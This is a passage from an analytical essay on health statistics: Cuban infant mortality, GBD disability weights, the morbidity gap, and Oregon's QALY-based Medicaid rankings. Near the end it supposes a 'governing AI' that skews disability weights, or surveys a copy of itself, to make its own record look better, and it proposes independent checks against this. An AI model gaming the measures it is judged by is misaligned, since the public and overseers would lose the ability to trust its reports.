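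Evidence about what doctors do to meet the targets is thinner. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018), in *Cuban infant mortality and longevity*, write that doctors face penalties for missing them and often perform abortions without the mother's clear consent when a scan shows an abnormality. They also write that a doctor who worries about a pregnant woman's behaviour may confine her in a maternity home, a state clinic where staff can supervise her. Their 2020 article also mentions forced sterilisations. Much of this comes from Hirschfeld, who interviewed Cubans about their health care. Interviews are a good way to learn about abuses that a government would never record, and they make it likely that some women were treated this way, but they can't establish how many.

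Cuba's abortion rate doesn't settle the matter. Berdine and colleagues put it at 72.8 abortions per 100 births, among the highest in the world, but a high rate is to be expected where women can easily end unwanted pregnancies. Abortion is legal in Cuba, and few other Latin American countries allowed it when IPS reported a Cuban rate of 52.5 per 100 births for 2004.

The most striking estimate of the effect on life expectancy depends heavily on a guess about coercion. Berdine and colleagues suppose that 5 percent of Cuban abortions are pressured ones that keep the infant mortality rate down. Correcting for these and for misrecorded deaths would lower male life expectancy by 1.46 to 1.79 years. Geloso, in an essay for AIER, an American free-market institute, attributes only 0.22 to 0.55 years to misrecording, so the other 1.24 years come from the assumption about abortions. Each infant death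 removes about 77 years of life, so a loss of 1.24 years per newborn equals 16 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, nearly three times the official rate for 2004. Geloso thinks 5 percent is low, given the interviews, but nobody has measured the actual share.

### Improving the average by choosing who is born

Ending risky pregnancies improves health statistics whether or not anyone pressures the women. Suppose 1,020 women are pregnant. Of these, 1,000 are carrying babies with good prospects, 4 of whom will die in infancy. The other 20 are carrying babies with serious heart defects, 10 of whom will die in infancy. If all the pregnancies continue, infant mortality is 14 deaths among 1,020 births, or 13.7 per 1,000. If the 20 women have abortions, it is 4.0 per 1,000. If children who survive infancy live to 78 on average, life expectancy at birth also rises by about nine months.

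The 1,000 other children are as healthy as before. Twenty children were never born, of whom ten would have died in infancy and ten would have lived. A measure that weights years by health could reward the practice more, because it would also count the absence of survivors with disabilities as an improvement. Disability advocates have a similar objection to quality weights.

Cuba does much of this selection openly. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that over 99 percent of pregnant Cuban women have a scan of the fetal heart and that many pregnancies end after doctors find a serious defect. A woman who wants the scan and chooses the abortion gets something she values, but a doctor who pushes her into it to meet a target does her a grave wrong. The infant mortality rate falls by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a health service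 is giving women care they want or pressuring them to meet its targets.

Confinement in a maternity home is different because it may save babies, through better food, rest and supervision. The objection is that the woman did not agree to it. *Prenatal Health in Cuba* points out that many American states jail women for endangering a fetus and offer them little treatment for addiction, so Cuba is not the only country that coerces pregnant women, and some others do so with less benefit to the women's health.

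### What remains after the corrections

*The virtues of repression* (2018), a response to Berdine and colleagues, accepts their adjustments but still calls Cuban health excellent by global standards. It also notes that democracies manipulate data, and that Cuba's government has kept its promises of health care, schooling, food and housing while violating political and civil rights. Geloso himself agrees that Cuba outperforms expectations after every adjustment. Cuba's 2004 infant mortality rate of 10.11 would have been the highest among the European countries in Gonzalez and Gilleskie's sample, but low for Latin America and close to Costa Rica's 9.4.

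People who would otherwise have died are alive because of this, and by Sen's argument that counts for a lot. People disagree about whether the government could have saved them without repression. Geloso and colleagues think it could not. They argue that a dictatorship can put resources into a single goal because nobody can stop it, and that the same power makes the country poor. They report an estimate that Cubans would be more than 30 percent richer without the revolution. They also believe that other kinds of care suffer. In 2015 Cuba had more maternal deaths per birth than Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico or Uruguay, even though it reported fewer infant deaths per birth than any of them.

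Costa Rica and Chile are evidence against the claim that repression was necessary for low infant mortality. In 2004, both had rates close to or below Cuba's corrected rate, under governments that voters could remove. Both were richer than Cuba, so the comparison is imperfect. But *Mortality Decline in Cuba* credits the decline to clean water, sanitation, schooling, family planning and redistributing income to the poor, none of which requires doctors to overrule patients.

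Some of Cuba's life expectancy may be a by-product of poverty. Berdine and colleagues report that Cuba has 55.8 cars per 1,000 people, against a Latin American average of 267, partly because the state restricts ownership. In Brazil, which has eight times as many cars per head as Cuba, road deaths reduce male life expectancy by 0.8 years. Having fewer cars makes Cubans safer, but few people would call that a success of the health system.

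### The fall since 2018

The official figures have since become much worse. The health ministry's infant mortality rate for 2025 was 9.9 per 1,000, up from 7.1 (The Rio Times, *Cuba’s Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000*, 2026). *Life Expectancy in Cuba Plummets for the First Time Since 1950* (Garcia, 2026) reports the ministry's figures and further ones that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, announced in Havana in November 2026.

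| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 78.8 (2020) | 74.4 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 4.0 (2020) | 9.9 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 37.4 (2019) | 44.1 |

Figures for 2026 so far cover only single provinces. Guantánamo had an infant mortality rate of 14, while Pinar del Río's was below 5. State media still treat a low rate as an achievement when a province has one, as Cubadebate did in *Pinar del Río mantiene baja mortalidad infantil y cero muertes maternas* (2026).

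Part of the national rise could be a change in record-keeping, as it was in the Soviet Union. The official rate has risen by 5.9 since 2020, which is within the range of 1.7 to 6.5 that corrections add to the 2004 rate. If doctors had only stopped recording infant deaths as stillbirths, late fetal deaths would have fallen as infant deaths rose, whereas worse care should increase both. But evidence that doesn't depend on how doctors classify births points strongly to worse care. Garcia reports power cuts of up to 20 hours a day, hospitals with only 30 percent of essential medicines, and a fall in survival among children with cancer from 85 to 65 percent.

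The government and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the rise in infant mortality. Main, Sammut and colleagues (2026) hold American sanctions mainly responsible in *US Sanctions and the Sharp Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba*. The United States tightened sanctions from 2017, Cuba's income from tourism fell by 59 percent between then and 2024, and hospitals struggled to buy even syringes. Main and colleagues cite a study of emerging economies that implies a recession adds about 4.5 infant deaths per 1,000 births, which would account for most of Cuba's increase. But that figure is an average over many countries, and it doesn't separate recessions caused by sanctions from those caused by a country's own government. The American fuel blockade, which Main and colleagues consider the most damaging measure, began in January 2026, so it can't explain the 2025 figures. Tedros also blamed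 sanctions, but said the government must recognise internal problems too.

If sanctions caused most of the decline, the bad figures are weaker evidence about the government than they seem. The same reasoning applies to the good figures. For decades Soviet subsidies and cheap credit largely offset the American embargo, as Main and colleagues describe, and the low rates of later years depended on imported supplies and on doctors who were willing to stay. An observer in 2018 could reasonably have concluded from a rate of about 4, or even a corrected rate of 8, that Cuba was good at keeping infants alive that year. The observer could not have told from the rate how long this would last, or what Cubans could do if it stopped.

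Many Cubans, unable to remove their government, have left the country. Cuba's population fell from 11.2 million in 2020 to 9.8 million in 2024, and 14ymedio's *Las autoridades admiten que Cuba registró en 2025 la mayor cifra* (2026) reports that half of those who left were children and young people. The country also lost nearly 30,800 doctors between 2021 and 2024, mostly to emigration, and this loss worsened care for the patients who stayed.

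## The Global Burden of Disease study: disability weights and the growing years of illness

Cuban doctors could improve the infant mortality rate by recording a death as a stillbirth, but a country's DALY total can improve without anyone changing a record. The total measures the healthy years people lose to early death and illness, and it depends on how severe researchers judge each illness to be. The most widely used judgements come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which the World Bank commissioned in the early 1990s and researchers at the University of Washington now lead. To turn an illness into DALYs, the researchers multiply the number of people who have it by a disability weight between 0 and 1. Doctors can't observe whether a blind person has lost 60 percent of full health or 20 percent, so the researchers have to ask people, and the answers have depended heavily on whom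 they asked and how.

### Ten experts and a trade-off

Ten medical experts valued 483 states of health for the version of GBD published in 1996, according to *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014). Their best-known method was the person trade-off. For example, an expert would say how many cases of blindness, *n*, a programme must prevent to be as good as one that prevents 1,000 deaths. The weight is 1,000 ÷ *n*, so an answer of 1,667 gives blindness a weight of 0.600, the value GBD used. The experts answered trade-off questions about only a few of the 483 states and placed the others by eye on a scale.

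Few people are well placed to answer such a question. *Disability Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that health experts may not know what a disability is like, while someone blind from birth has never experienced sight. The choice of panel also affects the result. Haagsma and colleagues describe a study in Zimbabwe in which health professionals and other residents ranked the same conditions. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

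### Why the study stopped weighting years by age and date

The original DALY also depended on when in life, and how far in the future, a person lost a healthy year. Age weighting multiplied each year by a number that rose and then fell with age:

age weight at age *x* = 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*)

The age weights are about 0.7 at age 5, 1.5 at 25 and 0.7 at 70. Young and middle-aged adults were given more weight on the reasoning that they support children and old people, so their illnesses harm others as well as themselves. Discounting reduced the value of future years by 3 percent for each year of delay, as economists already did with money. If planners discounted costs but not health, postponing almost any health programme would make it look cheaper, and they would have a reason never to start.

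The two adjustments changed which deaths counted most. With discounting alone, the loss from a death is (1 − e^(−0.03 × years lost)) ÷ 0.03. The death of a newborn who would have lived 80 years counts as 30.3 years, and the death of a 40-year-old who would have lived another 40 counts as 23.3. Preventing two deaths at 40 therefore saves 46.6 discounted years, compared with 30.3 for preventing one at birth, although either would save 80 years without discounting.

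*Interpreting the Morbidity Gap* (Morton, 2026) recounts how GBD dropped age weighting and discounting in 2010, after long criticism from economists. Critics objected to age weighting mainly because it confused how ill people are with how useful they are to others. A week of pneumonia takes as much health from a woman of 70 as from a woman of 25. Discounting made most of a child's future count for little just because it was far away. The researchers decided that the DALY should measure only lost health, and that governments should decide whether some people's health deserves priority.

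### "Which person is healthier?"

In the same revision, the researchers replaced the expert panel with a survey of 30,230 members of the public about 220 states of health. They interviewed people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed others online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. Salomon (2015) later added surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the resulting weights, notes that each description had at most 35 words and that GBD applies the same weights to every age, sex and place.

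Respondents only choose which of two people is healthier, so the researchers infer the difference in severity from how often they disagree. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions are about equally severe. If 69 percent choose the same person, a standard statistical model places the conditions half a unit apart on a severity scale, and if 84 percent do, one unit apart. The researchers combine thousands of such splits to place all the conditions on that scale.

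The line doesn't show where full health and death fall. To place them, the researchers asked some respondents to compare two health programmes, much as in the old trade-off. One programme prevents 1,000 immediate deaths, and the other keeps a larger number of people from getting a lifelong illness. If respondents are evenly divided when the second programme protects 5,000 people, the illness has a weight of roughly 0.2. The researchers used answers about a few dozen conditions to set the scale for all the others.

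Chatterjee and Gosselin (2015) compare the old and new weights in *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital’s interventions in India*. Blindness fell from 0.600 to 0.195, infertility from 0.180 to 0.011 and untreated terminal cancer from 0.809 to 0.519. Some weights rose, including severe diarrhoea, from 0.119 to 0.281. The wording of the question probably explains much of the change for blindness and infertility. A person who can't have children may be very unhappy about it and still be as healthy as anyone else. The cancer weight is harder to defend, since it implies that a year with untreated terminal cancer is worth almost half as much as a year in full health.

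### A country that improves on paper

A hypothetical country loses 200,000 years of life to early deaths each year, and only three conditions cause lasting ill health there. The numbers of people are invented, but the disability weights are from the GBD.

| Cause | People affected | Old weight | DALYs, old | New weight | DALYs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 100,000 | 0.600 | 60,000 | 0.195 | 19,500 |
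| Infertility | 200,000 | 0.180 | 36,000 | 0.011 | 2,200 |
| Untreated terminal cancer | 5,000 | 0.809 | 4,045 | 0.519 | 2,595 |
| Early deaths | | | 200,000 | | 200,000 |
| Total | | | 300,045 | | 224,295 |

The total falls by a quarter, even though nobody has recovered or lived longer. If the number of blind people had risen by half in the meantime, the total would still have fallen by more than a fifth. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* (Burton, Ramke and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 43 million people worldwide were blind in 2020. For this real population, the same revision cuts the healthy years lost annually from 25.8 million to 8.4 million.

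New weights can also change which treatments look worthwhile. Chatterjee and Gosselin applied both sets to 3,445 patients at a private hospital in northern India. Its operations averted 11,517 DALYs with the old weights and 9,401 with the new ones. Cataract surgery averted the most DALYs under the old weights, but its total fell from 2,599 to 156 under the new ones. Planned caesareans rose from 593 to 2,957, the highest total of any operation. A health ministry that funded operations by DALYs averted might have responded to the new weights by moving money from eye surgery to obstetrics.

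The hospital's figures somewhat exaggerate the effect. The closest match for cataract in the new list was moderate loss of sight, with a weight of 0.033, so part of the fall comes from a change of category. The calculation also multiplied every year gained by the disability weight, even when the operation prevented a death. An appendix operation on a 30-year-old woman with 54 years left to live counted as 54 × 0.326, or 18 DALYs, although it saved all 54 years if she would otherwise have died. The standard DALY formula depends less on the weights because it counts years lost to death in full.

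### Objections to the public's answers

Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, argued in 2013 that it was unclear what the new weights meant, because respondents could interpret "healthier" differently. One person may think a blind man is in poor health, while another thinks he is healthy but can't see. The weight for blindness is then an average of answers to two different questions. Chatterjee and Gosselin suspect that respondents also paid more attention to sudden pain than to lasting impairment. They propose that experts review the public's answers for inconsistencies, which would restore some of the old panel's influence.

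The weights also depend on how each condition is described. In 1996 the experts gave paraplegia a weight of 0.725, while the 2010 survey produced weights of 0.047 with treatment and 0.440 without. That survey's description of spinal cord injury left out incontinence, and its description of severe hearing loss left out social isolation. After critics objected, the researchers added both for the European surveys, and the weights rose as expected. The World Health Organization, which publishes its own DALY estimates, has used a higher weight for blindness than GBD's 0.195, so each blind person added more to its totals.

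Answers to the public surveys were similar across countries and levels of education, but few respondents came from East Asia. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, asked 37,318 people in Japan the same kinds of question. The Japanese weights correlated strongly with the global ones, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. Japanese respondents tended to rate injuries and the loss of sight or hearing as more severe, and mental illness and addiction as less severe.

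Some of these differences may reflect culture, but some are probably noise. The Japanese weight for a moderate acute infection was 0.424 and the weight for a severe one was 0.242, although people in any culture would probably consider the severe infection worse. When the researchers repeated a pair at the end of the questionnaire, respondents contradicted their first answer 21.6 percent of the time. The questions about preventing deaths failed because about half the respondents chose each programme whatever the illness, so Nomura and colleagues had to use the answers from the 2010 survey to set the scale. The Japanese survey therefore can't show whether people in Japan agree with others about how bad illness is compared with death.

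A single worldwide set of weights lets countries compare their totals. It also prevents a government from reporting a small burden of blindness just because its people have learned to expect little. But it gives being unable to walk the same weight in a city with ramps and lifts as in a village with unpaved roads.

### Asking a language model instead

Surveying tens of thousands of people is slow and expensive, whereas a language model can answer the same questions in minutes. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in features such as income, length of life and working conditions. The model and the humans placed similar values on several of these. The model's choice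 also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

The second result is less surprising because a model can predict people's preferences better than a person can simply by knowing what most people prefer. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one of two stories. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

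To estimate disability weights, a model would have to reproduce how much people disagree as well as the majority view, because the method infers severity from the size of the majority. A model that always named the healthier person correctly would rank the conditions in the right order but wouldn't show how much they differ in severity.

Abdel Haq and colleagues compared whole lives and did not produce disability weights. A model asked for disability weights might repeat the published ones, which it could have seen in training, so agreement with GBD would prove little. The Japanese answers would be a better test, since they often differ from the published weights.

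### A wider gap in almost every country

GBD also uses its disability weights to calculate healthy life expectancy. The morbidity gap is the difference between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy. *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world's life expectancy rose from 64.6 years in 1990 to 73.8 in 2023, while healthy life expectancy rose from 55.9 to 63.1. The gap grew from 8.8 years to 10.7. It widened in 203 of 204 countries and territories and was largest in the United States, at 14.0 years, followed by Australia and Canada. Most of the largest contributors are conditions that rarely kill, such as low back pain, depression, anxiety and hearing loss.

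Researchers had made three predictions about how longer lives would affect illness. Ernest Gruenberg warned in 1977 that medicine would expand the time people spent ill. Drugs that stopped chronically ill people from dying of pneumonia, for example, gave them more years with their chronic illness. James Fries predicted in 1980 that prevention would compress illness into a shorter period by delaying its onset while the length of life approached a biological limit. Kenneth Manton proposed a balance in 1982, in which people would be ill for longer but less severely. The table applies the three predictions to an invented person who used to fall ill at 65 and die at 75.

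| Outcome | Falls ill | Dies | Health lost in each year of illness | Healthy years lost to illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 | 75 | 1/2 | 5.0 |
| Compression (Fries) | 73 | 78 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Expansion (Gruenberg) | 65 | 80 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| Balance (Manton) | 65 | 80 | 1/3 | 5.0 |

The wider gap counts against Fries and, on its face, supports Gruenberg. In a weaker version of Fries's prediction, only the share of life in poor health falls. That share fell in about 15 percent of countries, but worldwide it rose from 13.6 to 14.5 percent.

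Gruenberg's explanation fits less well than his prediction. He expected medicine to keep people with chronic diseases alive, and it has. But bad backs and poor hearing are unlikely to kill anyone. Many of the people who now have them would once have died of something else first. Morton describes studies that remove one disease at a time from a life table. Removing cancer adds years of disability, because the people it would have killed live to ages when other disabilities are common. Removing arthritis, which disables many people but kills few, reduces the years of disability.

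### How much of the widening is worse health

Morton proves that if illness at each age stays the same and death rates fall, the morbidity gap must widen. He compares two life tables with the same invented illness rates at each age. The gap is 6.9 years when life expectancy is 66.9 years, and 9.4 years when it is 83.6.

Hay and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the real widening came from people living longer. If the share of life in poor health had stayed at its 1990 level, the world's gap in 2023 would have been 73.8 × 0.136 = 10.0 years. The table repeats the calculation for two regions.

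| Region | Gap in 1990 | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2023 with the 1990 share of life in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8.8 | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| High-income countries | 10.6 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Longer survival thus explains about two thirds of the increase in years of illness worldwide, nearly all of it in Africa, and 0.6 of the 2.1 years added in rich countries. These are minimum estimates. When death rates fall, people spend more of their lives at the ages when illness is most common, so the share of life in poor health rises even if people are no sicker at any given age. The estimate for rich countries is probably the furthest below the true figure, since most of the years they gained came late in life.

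Hay and colleagues also point out that the gap widened throughout adult life, not only in the final years, and take this as a sign that ill health builds up from early adulthood. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their measure at each age is the share of people still alive multiplied by their average loss of health. It therefore rises at age 50 if more people reach 50, even if their average health stays the same.

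Changes in diagnosis may explain part of the rest. Better tests, wider screening and new definitions of disease add cases to the records. A woman whose depression went unrecorded in 1990 may have a diagnosis in 2023 without being any worse off. GBD's statisticians try to correct for this, but Hay and colleagues concede that trends in illness are still hard to measure accurately.

GBD recalculates the whole period with one method, so a revision of the disability weights can't explain the trend. The weights do affect the size of the trend, because back pain and depression contribute so much to it. The world's gap in 2023 could plausibly be between 8.2 and 13.7 years. The increase since 1990 is more certain, at 1.3 to 2.6 years, because many of the same errors affect the estimates for both 1990 and 2023. The estimates for individual countries are too uncertain to establish a ranking. The United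 States ranks first, but its range of 10.8 to 17.5 years is almost the same as Australia's, which is 10.6 to 17.5.

The definition of disability matters even more than the weights. *Direct Healthy Life Expectancy Estimates from Life Tables with a Sullivan Extension* (2019) compares World Health Organization (WHO) and Eurostat estimates of the healthy years that Europeans lose. The estimates differ considerably for many countries. The WHO's come close to counting only severe disability, while Eurostat's come close to counting moderate disability as well.

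### When a narrower gap is bad news

Palestine was the only place where the morbidity gap did not widen between 1990 and 2023. Its gap rose from 10.1 years in 1990 to 11.5 in 2022, then fell to 9.8 in 2023, the year war broke out in Gaza. Haiti's gap was 3.7 years in 2010, when an earthquake devastated the capital, compared with 8.8 in 2020. The gap was probably lower in the years of the war and the earthquake because people died before they could grow old and ill. A ruler told to narrow the gap could do so by letting sick people die.

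DALYs can create a similar incentive. Morton and a colleague showed in 2009 that a planner who minimises DALYs may refuse a treatment that a planner who maximises health would provide. In the earlier cancer example, the woman's living to 78 instead of 76 removed only 1.5 years of life lost. If she spent the two extra years in a state as bad as untreated terminal cancer, they would add 2 × 0.809 = 1.6 DALYs under the old weights. The treatment would then raise her total DALYs, so the planner would refuse it. Under the new weights, the two years would add only 1.0 DALYs, so the planner would provide it.

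To judge a ruler fairly, people need to know how much the gap would have grown from longer survival alone. Under the governing AI in the first example, the gap grew from 7.6 years to 19.9. If illness at each age had stayed the same, it would have grown to a little under 10. More than ten years of the increase came from extra illness at the same ages, which is strong evidence that something went wrong. The AI could fairly attribute the rest to longer survival.

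### If the ruler sets the weights

That test uses average health losses at each age, so it depends on the disability weights. A governing AI that controlled the weights could lower them for conditions that had become more common. It could do this without inventing numbers, by writing descriptions of the conditions that leave out symptoms such as incontinence and then surveying the public honestly. It could also survey a language model, which might be a copy of itself.

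Some revisions to the weights are justified, so forbidding them all would be a poor remedy. Ten experts had no special authority to decide how bad blindness is for everyone, and public opinion changes. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports that anxiety and depression count for more in the newest British quality weights than they did in the 1990s.

GBD recalculates every earlier year, so a ruler can't use the old weights for its predecessor and the new ones for itself. But a ruler could still choose weights that favour its own record. Suppose that under the AI the number of blind people rises from 100,000 to 150,000, while the number with severe back pain, which has a weight of 0.3 in this example, falls from 200,000 to 150,000.

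| Weight for blindness | DALYs before the AI | DALYs under the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 120,000 | 135,000 | up 12.5% |
| 0.195 | 79,500 | 74,250 | down 6.6% |

Each row applies the same weights to both periods, and GBD has used both weights for blindness. If the AI can choose between them after seeing the counts, it can pick the one that shows an improvement. To prevent this, people the AI does not control would have to set the weights beforehand, or the AI would have to publish how many people have each condition so that others could apply their own weights. The choice wouldn't matter if every condition had become rarer at every age, because any set of weights would then show less illness at each age.

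## Oregon's ranked list and the dispute over quality-adjusted years

Researchers use GBD's disability weights mainly to describe how much illness there is. Around 1990, Oregon tried to use similar weights to decide which treatments poor people would receive.

Medicaid, which the federal and state governments fund jointly, pays for the health care of Americans with low incomes. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid from paying for organ transplants. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died that December. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes the remedy proposed by John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate. Medicaid covered only 57 percent of Oregonians below the poverty line. Kitzhaber wanted it to cover all of them but pay for fewer treatments. A commission would rank every treatment, and the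 legislature would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out.

### The formula of 1990

The commission's first list, released in May 1990, ranked treatments by their cost per QALY:

score = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Treatments with lower scores ranked higher. The net benefit was the average quality weight of treated patients minus the average for untreated patients. Doctors estimated how patients would fare, and 1,001 Oregonians rated the possible outcomes by telephone, from 0 for "as bad as death" to 100 for good health.

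Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The office worked through the formula for surgery on chronic ear infections. Treated patients had an average weight of 0.962 and untreated patients 0.721, a net benefit of 0.241. Over 69 years, that comes to 16.6 QALYs. The surgery cost $1,500, or about $90 per QALY. But the doctors had assumed that 15 percent of untreated patients would die within five years, which seems far too high for an ear infection. If the patients counted as dying for lack of surgery had been counted as healthy instead, the estimated benefit would have been less than half as large.

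The list ranked some trivial treatments above life-saving ones. Perry and Hotze (2011) note in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that Oregon might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency appendix surgery. David Hadorn, a physician who analysed the list in 1991, published the underlying figures.

| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years it lasts | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
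|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Appendix surgery | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.6 | $123 |

For the price of one appendix operation, Oregon could cap 151 teeth and gain 48.3 QALYs, compared with 46.6 from the operation. Hadorn thought people rejected this trade because they feel a duty to rescue someone in mortal danger, even if the money could buy many small benefits elsewhere. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman report the commission staff's view that the formula measured the cost of fixing a condition but not how much it mattered to fix it.

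Bad data may also have been to blame. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* and found almost no correlation (−0.08). The correlation for the 1991 list, which the commission made without the formula, was +0.39. Better data would have removed many of the absurdities, but any ranking by cost per QALY places a tooth cap above a life-saving operation if the cap is cheap enough.

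### Why the federal government refused the plan

For the 1991 list, the commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by its own judgement. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. The commission ordered the pairs within each category by net benefit, then moved many of them by hand. The Office of Technology Assessment found that this last step moved 24 percent of the pairs by at least 100 places. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 pairs.

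Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it on 3 August 1992, two years after Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to HHS (1992), the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. HHS's main evidence was the telephone survey, in which the public's ratings implied a weight of about 0.63 for life in a wheelchair, or 0.44 if someone else had to push it. The commission itself had reported that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than people who hadn't did.

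HHS also cited Oregon's own statistical analysis, which showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places. Alexander Capron, a specialist in law and medical ethics, objected that nobody, disabled or not, thinks all outcomes are equally good. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the survey had little effect on the final order. Some Oregonians suspected that President George H. W. Bush, who was seeking re-election, didn't want voters to associate him with rationing.

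The survey was a poor basis for ranking. More than a third of respondents gave inconsistent answers. On average, respondents deducted 0.215 from the quality-of-life weight for being overweight or having acne, but only 0.114 for losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma.

HHS had a better case against the categories, which did not depend on the survey. The plan put lifesaving treatments that restored full health in the first category and those that left the patient disabled in the third. HHS also objected that the plan would pay for liver transplants for patients with cirrhosis unless the cause was alcoholism, which the law counts as a disability.

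Oregon removed the survey and ranked treatments by whether they prevented death and then by whether they left patients free of symptoms. In January 1993 the Justice Department also objected to the symptom criterion. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* (1993) summarises the department's opinion that Oregon could consider medical effectiveness, but not whether a treatment removed every symptom or restored particular abilities. Oregon also could not refuse infertility treatment on the grounds that Oregonians placed little value on it. The Clinton administration approved the plan that March, with 29 conditions. Oregon then ranked treatments by deaths prevented, broke ties by cost and any remaining ties alphabetically, and let the commissioners move items by hand.

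Oregon changed its ranking method after the refusal, but Bodenheimer reports that 85 percent of items on the new list had almost the same rank as before. DiPrete and Coffman add that the commissioners relied more on their own judgement because the law had ruled out most measures of health. The public therefore had less explanation of why one treatment ranked above another.

### Twenty years of life at two different weights

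The British philosopher John Harris made the moral argument against QALYs in "QALYfying the value of life" (1987). Suppose a hospital can save only one of two people, each of whom would live another 20 years. One has no disability and a quality weight of 1.0. The other uses a wheelchair and has a weight of 0.7. Saving the first yields 20 × 1.0 = 20 QALYs, and saving the second yields 20 × 0.7 = 14. A planner who maximises QALYs would save the first person, and would also save 8 people like the first (160 QALYs) over 11 like the second (154 QALYs).

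Harris called this double jeopardy. The second person has already suffered a disability, and the planner now treats it as a reason to let them die. Harris thought everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to rescue, because each stands to lose everything.

The American philosopher Frances Kamm reaches a similar conclusion by asking which benefits should count. Suppose a doctor can either save one stranger, or save a different stranger and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives, and that it would be fairer to give the two strangers an equal chance. Being able to walk is worth far more than curing a sore throat, but it too may be the wrong kind of reason for choosing between two people who both want to live.

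Peter Singer and colleagues replied to Harris in 1995 by asking what people would choose if they didn't yet know whether they would be disabled. They argued that self-interested people would want the health service to maximise QALYs, since this would give each of them the best prospects. Their argument assumes that these people would value 14 years without a disability the same as 20 years with one. If disabled people would not give up six years to be rid of their disability, then both the weight given to life with a disability and the conclusion are wrong.

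Raising the weight creates a different problem. At a weight of 0.7, curing the second person's disability for 20 years gains 20 × (1.0 − 0.7) = 6 QALYs. At a weight of 1.0, saving that person's life counts for the full 20, but the cure counts for nothing, and so does preventing the disability in someone else. For any weight *w*:

value of saving the disabled person + value of the cure = 20*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20

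Raising the quality weight for life with a disability increases the QALYs credited for saving a disabled person's life, but reduces the QALYs credited for curing the disability by the same amount. Most disabled people want both rescue and treatment, so no single weight will satisfy them.

### Ways out of the dilemma

Health economists and regulators have several ways of changing the calculation. The table applies them to the same two people.

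| Method | Saving the person without a disability | Saving the disabled person | Curing the disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QALYs, weight 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Higher weight of 0.9, set by disabled people | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Counting only years of life | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| QALYs × 1.7 for people who are dying | 34 | 23.8 | 6 |
| Equal value of life years gained | 17 | 17 | 6 |

Letting disabled people set the weight reduces the bias, but it also reduces the value assigned to a cure. Counting only years of life removes the bias but gives no credit for relieving pain or restoring sight. NICE's multiplier of 1.7 for the most severe conditions applies to both people, because both are dying, so saving the disabled person's life still counts for 30 percent less.

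The equal value of life years gained (evLYG) comes closest to a solution. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, developed it to use alongside the QALY. It treats the two parts of a treatment's benefit differently:

evLYG = 0.851 × years of life added + gain in quality during years the patient would have lived anyway

The average quality weight of the American population is 0.851, and the method applies it to every added year, no matter who lives it. Saving either person therefore counts for 20 × 0.851, or about 17. A cure still counts for 6, since it improves years the patient would have lived anyway.

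This works only because the method leaves out the quality of the added years, which patients care about. Suppose one drug adds ten years at a weight of 0.8 and another adds ten years of constant nausea at 0.4. The first gains 8 QALYs and the second gains 4, but each gains 8.5 evLYG. If the second drug is slightly cheaper, it ranks as better value under evLYG. Ten added years in a state that most people consider worse than death would also count as 8.5 evLYG.

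It can also give different totals for the same result. Suppose one drug both saves the disabled person's life and cures the disability. All its benefit falls in added years, so it scores 17. If one drug saves the person's life and a second cures the disability a week later, the two drugs together score 17 + 6 = 23. A manufacturer would therefore do better to sell the two effects separately.

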